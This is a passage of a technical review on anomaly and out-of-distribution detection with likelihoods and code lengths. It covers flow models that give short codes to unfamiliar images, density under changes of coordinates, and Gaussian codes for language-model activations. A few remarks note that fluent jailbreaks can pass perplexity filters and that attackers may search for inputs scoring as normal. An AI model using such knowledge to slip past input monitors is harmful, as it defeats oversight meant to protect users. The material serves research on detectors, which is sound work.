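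This is a worst-case result, so its practical importance depends on where foreign inputs come from. A jammed sensor is unlikely to reproduce the right distribution of tails by accident. An attacker might well search for inputs that score as normal, and a fluent jailbreak can pass a perplexity filter even without such a search.

The exception is when the normal source could never produce any of the foreign inputs. A perfect model then gives them probability zero and an infinite code length, so detection is perfect. Zhang and colleagues think that photographs and house numbers are such a case, and they attribute the house numbers' short codes to errors in the trained models.

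### When a worse model detects better

If the best score is a ratio, improving the model of normal data does not necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data from N(2, 1). The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The model is perfect when μ is 0, but detection is best when μ is at minus infinity, where the model has infinite error on the normal data.

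The likelihood ratio rises steadily with x, so the best detector flags large values of x. A perfect model flags values far from 0 in either direction, so it raises false alarms on large negative ones. Moving μ to the left makes the negative values look normal and the positive ones strange.

The table works out the example for three values of μ, and adds a foreign source on the other side, at N(-2, 1).

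| Model mean μ | Bits wasted per normal input | AUROC against N(2, 1) | AUROC against N(-2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| -1 | 0.72 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| -5 | 18.0 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The wrong models do better against N(2, 1) because their error happens to match where the foreign data lie. When the foreign data lie on the other side of 0, the same error ruins the detector. If both sides are equally likely, the likelihood ratio depends only on the distance from 0, and the perfect model gives the best possible detector. Whether a good model is the right choice therefore depends on what we believe about the foreign source.

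In Zhang and colleagues' general construction, the model's density is proportional to P(x)/Q(x). Flagging its low-density inputs is the same as using the likelihood ratio, so this deliberately distorted model detects inputs from Q at least as well as a perfect model of P does.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in image models. They trained several sizes of RealNVP, a normalizing flow like Glow, on the celebrity faces of CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The models that fitted new faces worst were poor detectors, but better fit did not reliably improve detection, and the AUROC eventually fell as the likelihood of the faces rose.

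Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer, a network that generates images by removing noise in many steps, trained on ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Their score was the diffusion loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the noise added to an image and approximates an upper bound on the image's code length. The score worked fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on the Describable Textures collection, which includes images of patterns such as stripes. When they added noise to texture images, the network often reconstructed the images accurately, although it had never trained on that collection.

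These experiments are weaker evidence for the fourth view than the Gaussian example. Nobody knows the true density of faces or photographs, so a model can fit held-out images better and still be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. The diffusion loss is also only an approximation. Still, the results show that a lower loss on normal images is a poor guide to which model will detect anomalies best.

### The same cubes measured three ways

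Continuous data raise a further problem, because a density depends on the units and coordinates of the measurement. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the formula for changing variables. If z = f(x) is a smooth, invertible function of a single measurement x, then

density of z = density of x / |f'(x)|.

Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises.

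Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and the probability density of the side length s is 2s, so large cubes are more common than small ones. An inspector could record the side, the area of a face (s²) or the volume (s³). Each of these determines the other two, and the inspector's choice doesn't change the cubes.

| Quantity recorded | Density formula | Cube with side 0.1 | Cube with side 0.9 |
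|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 2s | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Area of a face | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume | 2/(3s) | 6.67 | 0.74 |

Perfect models of the cubes' side length, volume and area give different results. With side length, the small cube has one ninth of the large cube's density and looks more suspicious. With volume, the small cube has nine times the large cube's density, so the large cube looks more suspicious. With area, all cubes have the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell any two cubes apart.

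The probability of a range of cubes doesn't change in this way. One cube in a hundred has a side below 0.1 cm, whichever quantity the inspector records. Likelihood ratios don't change either, because the factor |f'(x)| appears in both densities and cancels. If foreign cubes are spread evenly by side, the ratio of foreign to normal density at s = 0.1 is 1/0.2 = 5. By volume, the ratio is 33.3/6.67, which is also 5.

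Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes can be almost arbitrary. Under mild conditions, for any continuous score that stays above some fixed positive number, there are coordinates in which every point's density equals its score. Requiring the transformed data to follow a standard distribution doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, some continuous, invertible transformation swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A flow that turns normal images into perfect Gaussian noise could therefore place a particular image near the centre or far from it.

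Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an object should not depend on how someone chose to represent it. One can reject this principle, because choosing to record an object's volume, for example, may express real knowledge about which differences matter. They don't object to using such knowledge, but they want engineers to state and justify it, and they note that people rarely justify using pixels or a particular set of learned features.

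Choosing the coordinates also means choosing Q. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that scoring by density is equivalent to using the best classifier for separating normal data from uniform noise. For the cubes, uniform noise is a different foreign source depending on which quantity is recorded. When area is recorded, the normal cubes are themselves uniform, so the implied foreign source is identical to the normal one and no classifier can separate them.

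Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to defend density. The first view's argument for density assumed that foreign data are evenly spread, and they suspect that some change of coordinates always makes them so. Finding those coordinates would still require knowing something about the foreign data. As a practical test, they modelled the internal features of an image classifier instead of pixels. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.869 for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and 0.731 with the roles reversed.

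### Inputs that already have probabilities

The cube argument does not apply directly to tokens, coin flips or 8-bit pixels. These inputs are discrete, so each has a probability instead of a density, and renaming the inputs does not change their probabilities. For example, encrypting a file with a fixed key changes none of the ideal code lengths if the model is converted to match. A prompt's code length under a language model therefore does not depend on the choice of coordinates the way a cube's density does.

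The reply covers only one-to-one relabelling. Someone still had to decide which inputs count as different, and Le Lan and Dinh cite tokenization as an example of this choice in language models. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed has probability 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. Under a model of breeds, every dog therefore takes 6.6 more bits to encode than a cat, although a detector meant to find other animals should treat dogs and cats alike.

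Le Lan and Dinh give a similar example with pixels. Nearly all the pixels are one of about 1,000 shades of black, roughly one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would call the white pixels odd. But white is about as probable as each shade of black, so a detector based on probability flags only the grey. Merging the blacks into one category would make white far less probable than black.

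Digital measurements also start as continuous quantities, which an instrument then rounds. If the inspector rounds the cubes' sides down to steps of 0.01, the cell containing the large cube is about nine times as probable as the one containing the small cube. If the inspector instead rounds the volumes down to steps of 0.01, the small cube's cell is about six times as probable as the large cube's. Relabelling the rounded values cannot remove this difference, because the two kinds of rounding group the cubes differently. Pixel values similarly depend on how a camera converts light into numbers.

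None of this affects the argument from Bayes' rule. The coin strings are discrete and have exact probabilities, yet the verdict on each still depends on the foreign source.

### A universal code as the alternative

Another answer is that the third view already supplies a Q, the very broad distribution defined by a universal code. When the foreign source is simple, using this distribution gives almost as much evidence against the model as using the source itself. The fair coin and the switch both have short descriptions, and the evidence favoring them over the 90% coin is hundreds of bits for B and C.

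The comparison becomes less useful when the foreign source is complicated or differs only slightly from the normal one. Describing the recorder means listing its 1,000 recordings, at about 469 bits each, so a universal code without access to them saves no bits on D. The 88% coin is simple, but 1,000 flips of it give only about 3 bits of evidence against the 90% coin on average, fewer than a code needs to learn the frequency from the string. An engineer who knew that the only possible fault was an 88% coin could use all 3 bits.

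Zhang and Wischik interpret several existing detectors as guesses at Q. A plain density threshold uses a constant, the correction by Serrà and colleagues uses a compressor, and other methods use a model of damaged training images or of a large, varied image collection. Zhang and Wischik regard the likelihood ratio as the principled method rather than a patch for a failed density test. They leave open which guess will work against many different foreign sources.

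A guess about anomalies based on real examples can detect them much better than a compressor, but it may not carry over to other inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did not reliably put hamsters or mice there, since they are more closely related to the normal classes. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists. Detectors trained on labelled anomalies can outperform those trained on normal data alone when the assumed anomalies are realistic, but can do worse when they are not.

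## Why image models give short codes to unfamiliar images

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs encodes a new one in about 10,600 bits, but an image of a house number in only about 7,300. If the true distribution of such photographs also gives each house-number image a higher probability than a typical photograph, even a perfect model would give house numbers shorter codes, and code length is the wrong test. If the true distribution instead gives house-number images almost no probability, the test is sound and the trained model is wrong.

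Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) lean towards the first answer, since they hold that a failed likelihood test doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncalibrated. Zhang and colleagues defend the second. Most of the other explanations concern how the short codes arise and are compatible with either answer.

### Entropy under a perfect model

In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) apply to images the same arithmetic that explains why the 99% coin went undetected. However well a model is trained, its average code length for photographs from the training distribution P cannot fall below their entropy, H(P). Even a perfect model M therefore gives images from another source Q shorter codes on average if H(Q) + D(Q‖M) is less than H(P). Here H(Q) is the entropy of the images from Q, and D(Q‖M) is the average number of extra bits needed to code them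 because M doesn't match Q.

A shorter average doesn't guarantee that most inputs have shorter codes, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound from Chebyshev's inequality. If the average code lengths differ by μ bits and the variances of the two code lengths add up to σ², a random foreign input has a shorter code than a random normal one with probability at least 1 - σ²/μ². For 1,000 flips of the 99% and 90% coins, μ is 285 and σ² is about 1,004, so the probability is at least 98.8%.

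This explanation predicts that the reversal happens only when the foreign images are simpler than the normal ones, as Nalisnick and colleagues observed. It also explains why subtracting the length under a second code helps. If R is the second code, the foreign inputs' average score becomes D(Q‖M) - D(Q‖R), because their entropy cancels.

The cancellation is not enough if R wastes many more bits on foreign images than on normal ones. Bomatter and colleagues applied Serrà and colleagues' correction, with PNG as the compressor, to a model trained on celebrity faces. The AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 0.179 to 0.077. PNG probably wastes more bits on house numbers than on faces, which would make the house numbers look even more normal after the subtraction.

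Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because nobody has a good way to estimate the entropy of high-dimensional data. They concede that the models' poor fit may be part of the problem. If the photograph source can never produce a house number, a perfect model would need infinitely many bits to encode one, but real models need only a few thousand.

### A very small error is enough

Zhang and colleagues base their argument on that point, although they admit that nobody can test whether the CIFAR-10 source could ever produce an image of a house number.

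Zhang and colleagues show that a tiny error is enough to make a model give short codes to house numbers, even though it never generates them. Suppose the normal source picks evenly among a million images and never produces any of 10,000 foreign images. If a model moves slightly over 1% of its probability onto the foreign images, each becomes more probable than any normal image, while the code for a normal image grows by only 0.015 bits, from 19.93. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and a normal image's code grows by about 0.00014 bits.

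The same reasoning applies to real images. A model that reserves a share ε of its probability for images of house numbers can encode each one in log2(1/ε) bits more than the best code for house numbers alone. That best code averages at most 7,300 bits, since Glow's code achieves this average. With ε = 2^(-3000), a house number would take at most 10,300 bits on average, fewer than the 10,600 that Glow uses for a photograph. The model would never generate a house number in practice, and its photograph codes would lengthen by far too little to measure.

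But this calculation applies equally to the true source. If one CIFAR-10 photograph in 2^3000 were a house number, a perfect model would also give house numbers short codes, provided that photographs need about as many bits as Glow gives them. No collection of photographs could be large enough to distinguish a share of 2^(-3000) from zero, so for real images, sampling cannot show whether the short codes are an error.

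Zhang and colleagues also showed that existing models can fit one set of images well while giving another set low likelihood. They trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST clothing and lower that of MNIST digits. The AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of new clothing images got less than 1% worse. Ordinary training doesn't find this solution because it penalises a model heavily for giving a training image almost no probability, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability elsewhere.

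The retrained model had seen digits labelled as foreign, so its success is not evidence of their true probability. The retraining may also not help with other foreign images. In a similar experiment, reported in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained the flow RealNVP to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces, but it still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

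If the short codes are errors, they are systematic. Random errors should differ between separately trained models, so a detector could flag images on which the models disagree. Bomatter and colleagues tested such a score with five models trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.332, better than the 0.105 of plain likelihood but still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues consider typicality the wrong way to fix the problem. Other sets are also small and hold nearly all the probability, so these properties, which are the usual argument for the typical set, don't single it out. In the coin example, we could replace string C in the typical set with string A, all heads. The new set would have the same number of members and slightly more probability, but C would now count as foreign and A as normal. They think the typicality test works on house numbers only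 because it happens to correct a known error, the unusually high likelihoods that the models give to some foreign images.

A defender of typicality can answer that a jammed sensor is much more likely to produce A than C. This is a good reason to flag A, but it comes from knowledge of likely faults, not from the typical set. Zhang and colleagues also object that perfect detection is impossible if a source of normal photographs can produce house numbers. This objection is weaker, because a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time can produce the same strings, yet 1,000 flips are almost always enough to tell them apart.

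### Neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows to find out where the short codes come from. RealNVP and Glow transform an image in a series of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixel values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for each of the others:

new value = (old value + t) × e^s.

Each stretched value shortens the image's code by s/ln 2 bits. But stretching also makes the value larger, and the final Gaussian gives large values long codes. A large s therefore shortens the code overall only when t nearly cancels the old value, that is, when the layer predicts the pixel accurately from the others. If the prediction error becomes ten times smaller, the layer can stretch the remainder ten times further and save log2 10 ≈ 3.3 bits on that pixel.

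Many layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each hidden pixel from its immediate neighbours. In nearly every image, a pixel surrounded by black is probably black. A network trained on images of clothing therefore predicts the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit well, even though its training data contained no digits. Large plain areas make the prediction even easier.

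To test this account, Kirichenko and colleagues made the shortcut harder to use. In one experiment, each layer had to predict half of the image from the other half. Later layers still predicted halves of unfamiliar digits almost perfectly, because earlier layers had encoded information about one half in the other. When the researchers divided the image in a pattern that slowed this transfer, the model gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits.

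In another experiment, the prediction network had to pass its information through a narrow layer of 100, 50 or 10 numbers. Narrower layers lowered the likelihood of digits without changing the likelihood of clothing. Neither this change nor the previous one fully solved the problem for flows trained on celebrity faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

The narrow-layer result is the best evidence that the short codes come at least partly from errors in the models. These flows fit clothing equally well but give digits different code lengths, so they cannot all be right. We can't tell from this result which flow is closest to the true density. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that a model can move its remaining probability onto any finite set of foreign images without changing its density on the training images, so the training score alone cannot determine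 how long the codes for foreign images should be.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local detail in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020). They compared each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood and scored an image by how common its differences were. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, on house numbers and on a large general collection ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96.

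They also mixed pairs of images, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one image and its position, or phase, from the other. People see mainly the image that supplied the phases, but the mixture's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the other.

A perfect code for photographs would also use fewer bits on smooth areas, so these correlations don't prove that the models are wrong. Changing the architecture is more informative. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. The new model compressed the normal images (clothing) much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but it detected the unfamiliar ones (digits) much better, with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.15.

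If the architecture causes the bias, subtracting another model's code length should work best when the two models have the same architecture. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, Glow alone had an AUROC of 0.088. Subtracting the code length of a second Glow, trained on the general image collection, raised it to 0.939, while using a PixelCNN++ trained on the same collection raised it only to 0.166.

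### High density with little probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how an image can have a high density under a flow that never generates anything like it. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very thin region can have a high density and almost no probability.

Their example is a model in three dimensions with two separate clusters. The normal cluster is shaped like a sheet, spreading a distance σ in two directions and a much smaller distance ε in the third. The foreign cluster is shaped like a thread, spreading σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If the thread holds a share δ of the probability, the density at its centre is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the sheet. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, one sample in a thousand falls in the thread,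 but the thread's peak density is about ten times the sheet's.

Each additional direction in which the foreign cluster is thin multiplies the ratio by σ/ε. With 100 such directions and σ/ε = 10, the foreign density could be ten billion times higher even if δ were 10^(-90). Kamkari and colleagues call the number of directions in which the data can vary around a point the local intrinsic dimension. Simple images have fewer such directions, which explains why the reversal goes only one way. If the foreign images varied in more directions than the normal ones, high density would also mean high probability, and the model would generate them.

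The explanation leads to a detector that accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high enough. Kamkari and colleagues report that it matches or beats earlier detectors built on the same models. Bomatter and colleagues point out that estimating the dimension requires a very large matrix of derivatives, which takes too much computation for modern flows.

Kamkari and colleagues assume, in agreement with Zhang and colleagues, that real photographs and house numbers don't overlap. They see their work as complementing the studies of neighbouring pixels. Geometry explains how a model can be badly wrong about a thin set of images while fitting nearly everything else, and the model's bias towards predictable pixels explains why that set contains house numbers.

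### Noise, speech and tables

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) bases a detection method on the entropy explanation. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to house-number images and encoded them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or celebrity faces. As the noise increased, the AUROC for separating these images from normal ones rose steadily, approaching 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. They added no noise to the normal images, so the experiment shows that Glow gives longer codes to more disordered images, which a flow biased towards smooth pixels would also do.

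A detector in use has no labels showing which images are unfamiliar, so Kim and Yoon use a separate pretrained network to compare each new image with the training images, and add more noise to those that don't resemble any of them. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of image collections. The method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. In that version, the separate network alone identifies the unfamiliar images, and the flow only measures the amount of noise.

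Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same reversal in a flow that synthesises speech. They attribute it to the model being more sensitive to low-level structure than to meaning. To detect mispronounced speech sounds, they measured the path along which the flow carries each sound, which worked better than likelihood on a benchmark of real recordings.

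The effect weakens or disappears when the flow encodes learned features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through a classifier trained on ImageNet and fitted RealNVP to its 1,792 output features. The AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.06 to 0.73, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from celebrity faces rose from 0.06 to above 0.99. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure.

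Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow could not separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 using pixels, with AUROCs of 0.517 and 0.492 in the two directions. Järve and colleagues did much better with a density model of a classifier's features. In both studies of features, though, training the classifier had already determined which differences between images matter, so the density model didn't have to learn them.

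The problem seldom appears in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in a benchmark. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and the next best was 0.836. They had tuned every method to maximise this average, so the absolute figures are probably too high.

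They also claim that the reversal is rare, but their definition of it is lenient. They count a failure only if most rival detectors beat the flow and even the narrowest of those wins is substantial. The flow had an AUROC below 0.5 on the yeast dataset, but this didn't count because only 7 of 13 rivals did better and one of them won by just 0.0002. A single narrow win can therefore keep a result from counting as a failure, even if twelve other detectors are far ahead of the flow. The flow's high average AUROC is better evidence that the reversal is rare.

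Kim and colleagues attribute the result to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a small image. All the explanations predict an improvement on such data, because two sources with few columns are unlikely to differ in entropy by thousands of bits, the model has no neighbouring pixels to exploit, and a cluster of unfamiliar inputs can be thin in only a few directions.

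### An experiment with a known density

The explanations based on entropy, local features and geometry are compatible. Images of house numbers are simple, vary in fewer directions than photographs, and have pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. The disagreement is about whether a perfect model of photographs would also give house numbers short codes. Zhang and colleagues say it would not, while the typical-set explanation and the strong form of the entropy explanation imply that it would.

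Separating the two answers requires knowing the true density. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this experiment for another purpose. They treated a published Glow model as the true source, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model used 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, compared with 3.45 for the true source, so its error could be measured exactly and was about 680 bits per image. They then used celebrity faces as the unfamiliar images and detected them with an AUROC of 0.96 using the true density and 0.98 using the smaller model.

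Likelihood fails worse on some images than on faces, but repeating the test with house numbers would create a new problem. Glow already gives house numbers short codes, so treating it as the true source would guarantee the reversal. Kamkari and colleagues in effect showed this with a flow trained on clothing, which gives lower likelihoods to the images it generates than to handwritten digits. The flow is a perfect model of the images it generates, so estimation error cannot be the cause. This proves that a perfect model of an image-like source can fail, but the source includes any mistakes the flow made about real clothing.

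A decisive test needs a source whose probabilities are specified by hand rather than learned from data. For example, a program could pick a textured object from a finite list, place it at random and change each pixel by a small, bounded random amount. The experimenter could compute the exact probability of any image by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the program could produce it. A second program would draw plain digits as the unfamiliar images. After training a flow on the first program's output, the experimenter could compare each digit's code length under the flow with its code length under the first program.

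| Explanation | Digits under the true source | Digits under the trained flow | What should lengthen the flow's codes for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | short | short | making the digits more varied |
| Estimation error | long or infinite | short | training that removes stray probability |
| Local features | either | short | a network that cannot rely on neighbouring pixels |
| Geometry, as Kamkari and colleagues apply it | long or infinite | short | digits that vary in more directions |

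The experimenter could also set the probability that the first program draws a plain digit, for example to one in a million, 2^(-100) or zero. If the flow still gives digits short codes when that probability is zero, the flow is wrong. If the true codes for digits are shorter than those for ordinary images even at 2^(-100), a perfect model would also give digits shorter codes, although nobody would ever see the program draw one.

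## What a bit means for a vector of activations

Density models have sometimes worked better on a network's learned features than on raw pixels. In a language model, the corresponding features are its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B has 4,096 numbers per token. The code length of such a vector depends on how finely an engineer rounds it, which code they choose, and how they combine thousands of directions and many tokens.

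### Rounding

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so no finite code can specify every continuous vector exactly. The engineer has to round each of its d numbers to a grid with some step δ. The probability of landing in a particular cell of the grid is roughly the density multiplied by the cell's volume, δ^d, so

code length ≈ -log2 p(x) - d log2 δ.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the one-dimensional version of this formula. Halving the step adds one bit per dimension, so every vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 more bits to describe.

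The rounding term also explains how a density can exceed 1 without giving a negative code length. *Minimum Description Length Clustering to Measure Meaningful Image Complexity* (Mahon and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives the example of a narrow Gaussian with a density of 5 at its mean, where -log2 5 is -2.3. If the step is 0.01, the cell around the mean has a probability of about 0.05, and its codeword takes 4.3 bits. Grünwald treats -log2 p(x) as a code length "at unit precision", which means a step of 1, but that is far too coarse for the approximation to hold for this Gaussian.

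If an activation vector takes 22,000 bits, that number therefore mostly reflects the choice of grid. The difference in bits between two vectors under the same code does not depend on the grid's step size, and neither does the difference between two codes for the same vector, because the rounding term cancels. Percentage differences do depend on the step size, so a vector that needs 10% more bits than another on a coarse grid may need only 2% more on a fine one.

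Computers already round activations, but on an uneven grid. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but 32 apart near 8,000. The rounding term therefore varies from vector to vector and no longer cancels. Detectors usually avoid this by comparing densities, which amounts to assuming an even grid.

### Activations are a function of the text

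Anyone who has the text and the network's weights can compute the activations by running the network. Describing an activation to them takes only the few extra bits that specify its layer and token.

The text can also be recovered from the activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token of a standard transformer. The network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so two prompts can produce the same vector only for a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting, and training does not move the weights into that set. They made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered prompts exactly from the activations at every position, by trying possible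 tokens one position at a time until the computed vector matched the observed one. The proof does not cover networks that round their numbers coarsely.

This means that the exact last-token vector has the same probability as the prompt that produces it. A perfect code for exact activations would therefore give each vector the same code length as its prompt. If a prompt has 20 tokens at 4 bits each, its last activation would take 80 bits under this code. A Gaussian code that rounds to a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 22,000 bits for a typical vector of 4,096 numbers. Finer rounding would stop lengthening the perfect code once every prompt has a different rounded vector, but the Gaussian code would keep growing by 4,096 bits with every halving of the rounding step.

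The perfect code would be no better than perplexity at detecting fluent jailbreaks. An imperfect code may be more useful because it gives similar lengths to nearby vectors, and the network may have placed prompts with similar meanings close together. But the number of bits then depends on how the network arranged the vectors and on which code was chosen, much as the probability density of a cube depended on whether the inspector recorded its side or its volume.

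### Differences that a layer hides

Even if two prompts never produce identical vectors, the difference between the vectors may be too small to detect. Nikolaou and colleagues counted vectors as colliding only if they were less than a millionth apart, a much stricter definition of a collision than a detector needs. A layer can preserve evidence that an input is unusual but make it negligible compared with the ordinary variation among activations.

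Image classifiers can lose all evidence that an input is unusual, since their final features often contain fewer numbers than the image. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because the training task hadn't required the network to distinguish the two. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

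To estimate how much evidence remains in larger classifiers, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier fitted to labelled features of both normal and foreign images. A real detector would not have the foreign examples. They did this for four networks trained on ImageNet photographs, using three collections of foreign images. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. With features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data, its error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from outside the usual ImageNet classes.

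Li and colleagues treat the oracle's error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. But it is a limit only on linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better with a curved boundary. This matters less for the dog example, because the overlap was visible when they plotted the features.

### The Gaussian code

The simplest code for activations assumes that normal vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The density is

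p(x) = (2π)^(-d/2) |Σ|^(-1/2) e^(-M²/2), with M² = (x - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x - μ),

where M is the Mahalanobis distance. Taking -log2 of the density and adding the rounding term gives

code length = M² / (2 ln 2) + ½ log2((2π)^d |Σ|) - d log2 δ.

The ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Only the first term depends on the vector, so the variable part of the code length is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by 2 ln 2 (about 1.386).

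M² is easier to interpret if we rotate the axes to the principal components, the directions along which the training vectors' coordinates are uncorrelated. If zi is a vector's deviation from the mean along the i-th component, in standard deviations, then M² = z1² + z2² + ... + zd². One standard deviation along any component adds 0.72 bits to the description length, three add 6.5, five add 18 and ten add 72.

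For a normal vector, each z² has an average of 1 and a variance of 2. With d = 4,096, the variable part therefore has

- a mean of 4,096 / (2 ln 2) = 2,955 bits
- a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) / (2 ln 2) = 65 bits.

Suppose an anomaly shifts the vector by five standard deviations along a single direction. An ordinary vector would deviate that far along a given direction less than once in a million draws. But the shift adds only 18 bits on average to the total code length, about a quarter of that total's usual spread. Ranking vectors by total code length would therefore detect the anomaly with an AUROC of only 0.58, while ranking them by their deviation along the affected direction would give an AUROC above 0.999.

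With a threshold that flags 1% of normal vectors, the total catches only about 2% of these anomalies. The shift would have to reach about 14.5 standard deviations before the total caught half of them. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations in every direction would have the same effect on the total. The Gaussian code therefore detects small changes spread over the whole vector well, but it can miss a large change in one direction.

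An engineer could instead check all 4,096 directions separately. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each check would need a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations, which would catch about 60% of the five-standard-deviation shifts. The improvement depends on the shift lying along one of these directions. If the shift is spread evenly over 100 of them, the activations move by only half a standard deviation along each, and the separate checks miss it too.

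Under the third view, another code could describe the vector as normal except in one direction. Specifying which of the 4,096 directions takes log2 4,096 = 12 bits. That leaves 6 of the 18 bits for the size of the shift, so this code saves very little.

### Estimating the covariance

These figures assume that the engineer knows the true covariance. In practice, the engineer must estimate it from examples, and a covariance matrix for d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. *DANTE* (2026), a study of anomalies in gravitational-wave data, used vectors of 384 numbers, which require 73,920 entries, but had fewer than 100 samples to fit them. For 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries.

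With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions. Any deviation along those directions gets an infinite code length, even if the vector is ordinary. More samples than dimensions avoids the infinities, but the estimate still fits the training vectors too closely. The table shows the average variable part for Gaussian vectors, calculated with the standard formula for the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix.

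| Training vectors | Average for training vectors | Average for new normal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (2 per dimension) | 2,954 | 5,912 |
| 40,960 (10 per dimension) | 2,955 | 3,283 |
| 409,600 (100 per dimension) | 2,955 | 2,985 |

With ten training vectors per dimension, the description length of an average new vector is still five standard deviations above the training average. A threshold set on the training vectors would therefore flag nearly every normal input. Setting the threshold on held-out vectors corrects this, but it does not make the covariance estimate more accurate.

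A common remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated matrix with

(1 - λ) × estimated covariance + λ × average variance × identity matrix.

This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which uses Mahalanobis distance to inspect industrial products, describes two standard rules for choosing λ from the data, Ledoit-Wolf and Oracle Approximating Shrinkage, and an optional minimum for the variance in any direction. This minimum can greatly change the code length. If normal vectors have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, a deviation of 0.05 adds 18 bits to the code length, but it adds only 0.2 bits if the minimum standard deviation is 0.1.

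### Unequal scales and heavy tails

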